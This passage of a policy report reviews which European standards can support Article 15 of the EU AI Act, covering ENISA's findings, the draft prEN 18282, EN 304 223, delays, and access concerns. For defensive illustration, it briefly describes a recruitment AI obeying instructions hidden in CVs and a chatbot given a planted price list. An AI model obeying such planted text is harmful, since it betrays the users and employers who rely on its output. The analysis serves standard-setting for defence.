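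Parliament's additions in 2023 are more likely to have been influenced by ENISA and ETSI, because by then ENISA had published its list of controls and ETSI had described both poisoned models and attacks on confidentiality. But researchers had also described these attacks, and Parliament didn't name a source in its amendments to Article 15.

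## Which standards will show that a system complies?

No European standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have a draft on cybersecurity and have restarted their work on accuracy and robustness. ETSI's finished standard, EN 304 223, has no legal link to the Act.

### What ENISA found in 2023

In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, published while the Act was still a proposal, ENISA examined which standards could support the Act's security requirements. It defined AI cybersecurity narrowly as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's models, data and processes, and broadly as also including features that make a system trustworthy, such as data quality, human oversight, robustness and traceability. ENISA mainly used the narrow definition but argued that the two overlap. For example, an employer who reviews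 a recruitment program's rankings for unfairness may also notice that someone has tampered with the program.

JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee on cybersecurity, was working on the narrow meaning and JTC 21 on the broad one. ENISA warned that this split could produce two conflicting sets of standards for the same property, and recommended formal links between cybersecurity and AI committees.

ENISA also considered the general standards ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security, ISO/IEC 27002 for security controls, and ISO 9001 for quality management. It concluded that, because AI is essentially software, these standards could reduce some of the risks with guidance on how to apply them. For example, quality standards already cover data manipulation but don't identify poisoning as a form of it.

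Guidance alone would not be enough, partly because ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations rather than systems. A recruitment company could control access to its servers perfectly and still sell a program that obeys instructions hidden in CVs. ENISA therefore wanted an analysis of each system as well. It also identified several gaps in the standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows how far standards bodies had filled them by July 2026.

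| Gap in 2023 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracing data and components through a system's life | A published ISO/IEC series on data quality; a JTC 21 draft on datasets |
| Metrics and tests suited to machine learning | An ISO/IEC series on testing AI, still in development |
| Defences too immature to standardise, especially against poisoning and adversarial examples | A JTC 21 draft on cybersecurity |
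| Skills of the people who assess AI systems | ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of AI management systems; a JTC 21 draft on conformity assessment |

ENISA thought the first gap was mainly in practice, because several standards and drafts already covered traceability well. The third gap is harder for standards committees to close, because researchers were still working on defences and, as ENISA had warned in 2021, their results were hard to compare.

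### The Commission's request

In May 2023, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) had already listed most of them, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The adopted request lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, although Article 15 of the AI Act covers all three.

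For robustness, the Commission wanted specifications that take account of errors, faults and inconsistencies, and of how a system interacts with its surroundings. For cybersecurity, it wanted organisational and technical measures against attacks on training data, on models, and on the ordinary computer systems around them. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission also recognised in its request that standards should at least offer a range of technical options, so that providers can choose ones that suit their system's purpose. JTC 21 now works to a newer version of the request, from 2025.

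The Commission likely had several reasons for leaving ETSI out. Cybersecurity was only one of the ten areas, and JTC 21 already covered AI as a whole. ETSI's AI security group was not yet eligible for requested work in May 2023. The Commission also distrusted ETSI's voting system, complaining in its February 2022 standardisation strategy that some multinationals had acquired more votes than the bodies that represent all interested parties.

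ETSI therefore has no formal part in answering the request, though Cadzow maintained that ETSI's work was still valid for the Act. JTC 21 may also consider adopting standards from other organisations. Its cybersecurity draft has no normative references (outside documents that users of a standard must also apply), so it does not require users to apply ETSI's work.

Patrick Bezombes, who wrote ENISA's 2023 report with Cadzow and a third expert, also appears as a convenor in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for JTC 21's accuracy standard.

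### The cybersecurity draft

JTC 21 released prEN 18282 for public enquiry in May 2026. Its scope follows Article 15 closely and covers the same five weaknesses: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft is meant for high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too.

The company that sells the recruitment program could follow the draft's method like this:

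1. It describes the circumstances, such as who can submit CVs, where the program runs and which assets need protection.
2. It looks for vulnerabilities specific to AI. Here, the model reads its instructions and the CVs in one stream of text.
3. It identifies threats that could exploit them, such as an applicant who hides "recommend this candidate" in a CV.
4. It decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept.
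5. It selects measures to deal with the rest.
6. It tests the program.
7. It documents all of this and puts the relevant parts in the instructions for use.

prEN 18282 differs most from EN 304 223 in the fifth step. For each of the five weaknesses, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. For example, if the company worried about poisoned training data, it might vet its data suppliers (prevent) and check a random sample of labels (detect). If it found wrong labels, it could withdraw the model (respond) and retrain it on clean data (resolve). Meanwhile, a person could review every rejection to limit the harm (control). EN 304 223 covers poisoned data with a general instruction to check and sanitise it.

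The draft also covers more kinds of testing than ETSI's TR 104 066, whose 20 attack techniques all concern evasion. It has clauses on resistance to poisoning, confidentiality, and what testers should assume an attacker knows. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room to set pass marks for different kinds of system.

The draft treats prompt injection more clearly than EN 304 223 does. It defines both the direct and indirect forms, and the second definition covers any attacker who plants instructions in material the system reads. But the draft's clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long.

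**ISO/IEC 27090.** JTC 21 based its definition of data poisoning on this planned international guide to security threats against AI systems. The guide was at an early stage when ENISA reviewed it in 2023, and JTC 21 cited it as a draft international standard in 2026. JTC 21's definition also covers material that a system looks up while in use. Slipping a false price list into the documents that a shop's chatbot searches therefore counts as poisoning, even if the model's training data is clean. A provider can apply prEN 18282 without following ISO/IEC 27090, which is cited only as a source.

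One limit of the draft is that it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, although the Joint Research Centre reads Article 15 as applying to the whole system. A company could follow every clause and still have its model stolen by an intruder who guesses an administrator's password. The company would have to show by other means that its servers are secure, for example through its work under the Cyber Resilience Act.

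Providers can also use alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as they justify this in their technical documentation. This is sensible given the immature research ENISA described, since a standard shouldn't require a defence that doesn't exist for a particular kind of model. But this option has the same weakness as the written justifications in EN 304 223.

JTC 21 stated that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. A company with a presumption of conformity could therefore still have an unsafe system.

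The German standards body, DIN, ran its public enquiry on the draft until 15 July 2026. JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments, and the text could change. The draft is not yet a European Standard.

### Accuracy and robustness start again

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a two-part framework on trustworthiness. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, describes the draft as containing general requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The draft moved through the committee's early stages between January and May 2026.

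JTC 21 then divided the framework into five parts. Part 2 now covers transparency, part 4 accuracy, and part 5 robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for the robustness part gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026, the same as for the accuracy part. DIN lists no draft of either.

The change has left some confusing records. For a time, DIN listed part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that mentions only transparency. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, tells companies in its *Robustness guideline* to watch prEN 18229-2 for the coming rules on robustness, which that part no longer covers.

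Starting again also gives JTC 21 a chance to address a serious criticism. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, so calling a system "robust" means little without saying which aspect of its performance should stay stable, under what disturbance and in what environment. The recruitment company, for example, might promise that the same ten applicants will stay at the top of the list (the aspect of performance) when CVs are badly scanned (the disturbance) in an office that receives them on paper (the environment). A tester could check that promise, but an employer in another country might care more about CVs in two languages and would need a different test.

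According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the planned standards were too general to help providers choose such tests. But one standard for every sector can't list the right test for each product, and any figure it set might soon be out of date. The old draft's method for adapting requirements was one way to address this. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes another, a layered framework in which more specific standards build on the general one. ENISA had recommended a similar approach in 2023, with standards for particular sectors where needed.

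The layered approach is more promising, because companies that choose their own tests can choose easy ones. If companies that sell recruitment software had to report results on the same set of damaged CVs, employers could compare their products. But every extra layer needs its own committee and vote, and JTC 21 is already late with the first layer.

### Does EN 304 223 count?

Following EN 304 223 does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission did not request the standard in support of the Act and has not cited it in the Official Journal. The entry for JTC 21's quality management standard in iTeh's catalogue mentions the AI Act, while the Estonian entry for EN 304 223 does not.

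ETSI has compared its documents with the Act in a Technical Report, TR 104 065. According to Cadzow, the report covers work from all of ETSI's committees and looks for gaps. He told the May 2025 workshop that TS 104 223, the specification that became EN 304 223, maps to most of the Act's requirements. But a mapping shows only that two documents deal with the same subject. For example, Article 15 and EN 304 223 both cover confidentiality attacks, but the standard only recommends that companies consider membership inference when they model threats, so a provider could skip this, comply with the standard and still fall short of the Act.

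A provider can still gain a good deal by applying EN 304 223 now. The standard is free to download, and much of the work should carry over to prEN 18282.

| Work done for EN 304 223 | Related clauses in prEN 18282 | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of assets | Circumstances and assets | Items on the draft's own list of AI-specific assets |
| Threat modelling and risk management | Vulnerabilities, threats and risks | Confidentiality attacks |
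| Testing before release | Verification and testing | Separate tests for poisoning, evasion and confidentiality |
| Records of data, models and prompts | Documentation | Reasons for using alternative measures |

These records would also help if a national authority questioned the system. The company could show what it had considered and point out that national standards bodies across Europe had approved the method. The authority might find this persuasive, but it would not have to presume that the system complies.

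Companies that follow both texts should note that prEN 18282 uses "operator" in the Act's broad sense, not ETSI's.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission's 2023 request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part in JTC 21's work, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported in September 2024, seven months before the deadline, that the committee had voted on its proposal for a cybersecurity standard. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025) warned of delays but still predicted that drafts would go out for consultation that summer. The cybersecurity draft went out in May 2026.

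Some of the delay was built into the plan, because the Commission sent its request a year before the EU adopted the Act and the committee had to start work while the law was still changing. Parliament's amendments on model poisoning and confidentiality attacks came a month after the request. The subject was also difficult, as ENISA had warned, and the committee needed more specialists. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standardisation, appealed for people who knew about robustness or accuracy. A European Standard also needs broad agreement among the members of CEN and CENELEC, which come from 34 countries.

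CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards". CEN and CENELEC responded with exceptional measures. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that these included publishing a draft directly after a positive enquiry vote, to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026. Skipping the final vote saves months, but national bodies lose a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

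One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process and become the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It went to enquiry on 30 October 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced it had cited the standard in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it supports the Act's duty to have a quality management system rather than the requirements of Article 15.

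EN 18286 took almost a year to go from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission could cite the cybersecurity standard in about May 2027, roughly seven months before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment software. The robustness standard would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be ready in time. That looks very unlikely, because the project began in August and has no public draft. JTC 21 can reuse material from the old part 2, but providers should plan for the possibility that the robustness duty will apply before the standard is ready.

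Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies deliver late or their work is inadequate. These also give a presumption of conformity. But Commission staff would face the same unsettled research, with less help from the engineers who build the systems.

In October, the Commission also proposed reforms to the wider standards system that aim to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). New rules would probably come too late to help with the first AI Act standards.

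### Who writes the standards, and who can read them?

Critics say companies have too much influence over JTC 21. Some of the firms that send experts will have to follow the standards, so they have an interest in requirements they already meet. They can also afford to pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which a small charity usually can't.

The committee has tried to widen participation through an Inclusiveness Task Group, co-chaired by representatives of ETUC and the consumer organisation ANEC. Civil society groups have contributed papers on subjects such as how AI standards relate to a product's life cycle. National standards bodies, rather than companies, vote on the final text. These safeguards help, but working groups settle much of a standard's content before anyone votes, and outsiders can't easily see who argued for what.

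The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received a complaint about JTC 21. The complainant objected that the public had no access to the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups, raised concerns about who sits on the committee, and proposed transparency rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Anjinho took the matter up with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November. She acknowledged the efforts at inclusiveness but considered the remaining issues significant, because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

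Price is another obstacle. DIN sells the English draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, and the free sample is mainly the contents list, scope and definitions. A large company can easily pay that, but a researcher checking how a dozen related standards fit together could spend well over €1,000. In 2023, even ENISA found it almost impossible to access the content of many AI standards, especially drafts, and so could not judge them beyond their titles.

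Standards bodies reply that sales help to pay for their work, and some let people read drafts for free while an enquiry is open. The Court of Justice weakened the case for charging in 2024, when it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing a set of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. That ruling concerned finished standards that were already part of EU law, so it does less for people who want to influence a draft while it can still be changed. ETSI shows that free access is possible, but its members pay for much of its work, which brings back the problem of company influence.

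### What a provider can rely on today

A provider designing a product now can't wait for every standard to be published. It can rely on EN 18286 for its quality management system, but for Article 15 it has to make its own case, using the Act's text and whatever evidence it can gather.

For cybersecurity, prEN 18282 is the best guide so far to what a harmonised standard will probably contain. A sensible provider would use it to plan measures and tests for each kind of attack, use EN 304 223 for general security work, and check both against the final text when it appears. The provider shouldn't claim that its product complies with a harmonised cybersecurity standard, because none exists yet.

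AESIA has published practical guides on accuracy and robustness, including its *Accuracy guideline*. The guides are not legally binding, and the agency intends to update them as the standards develop. A provider can also write down specific promises of the kind *Lost in Vagueness* suggests, test whether its system meets them and keep the results.

The missing standards matter most to companies that sell biometric systems, such as face recognition. Under Article 43 of the Act, these companies can assess their own high-risk systems only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they have to bring in an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The recruitment company can assess its own program either way, but until the standards exist, it has to decide for itself how much security is enough.
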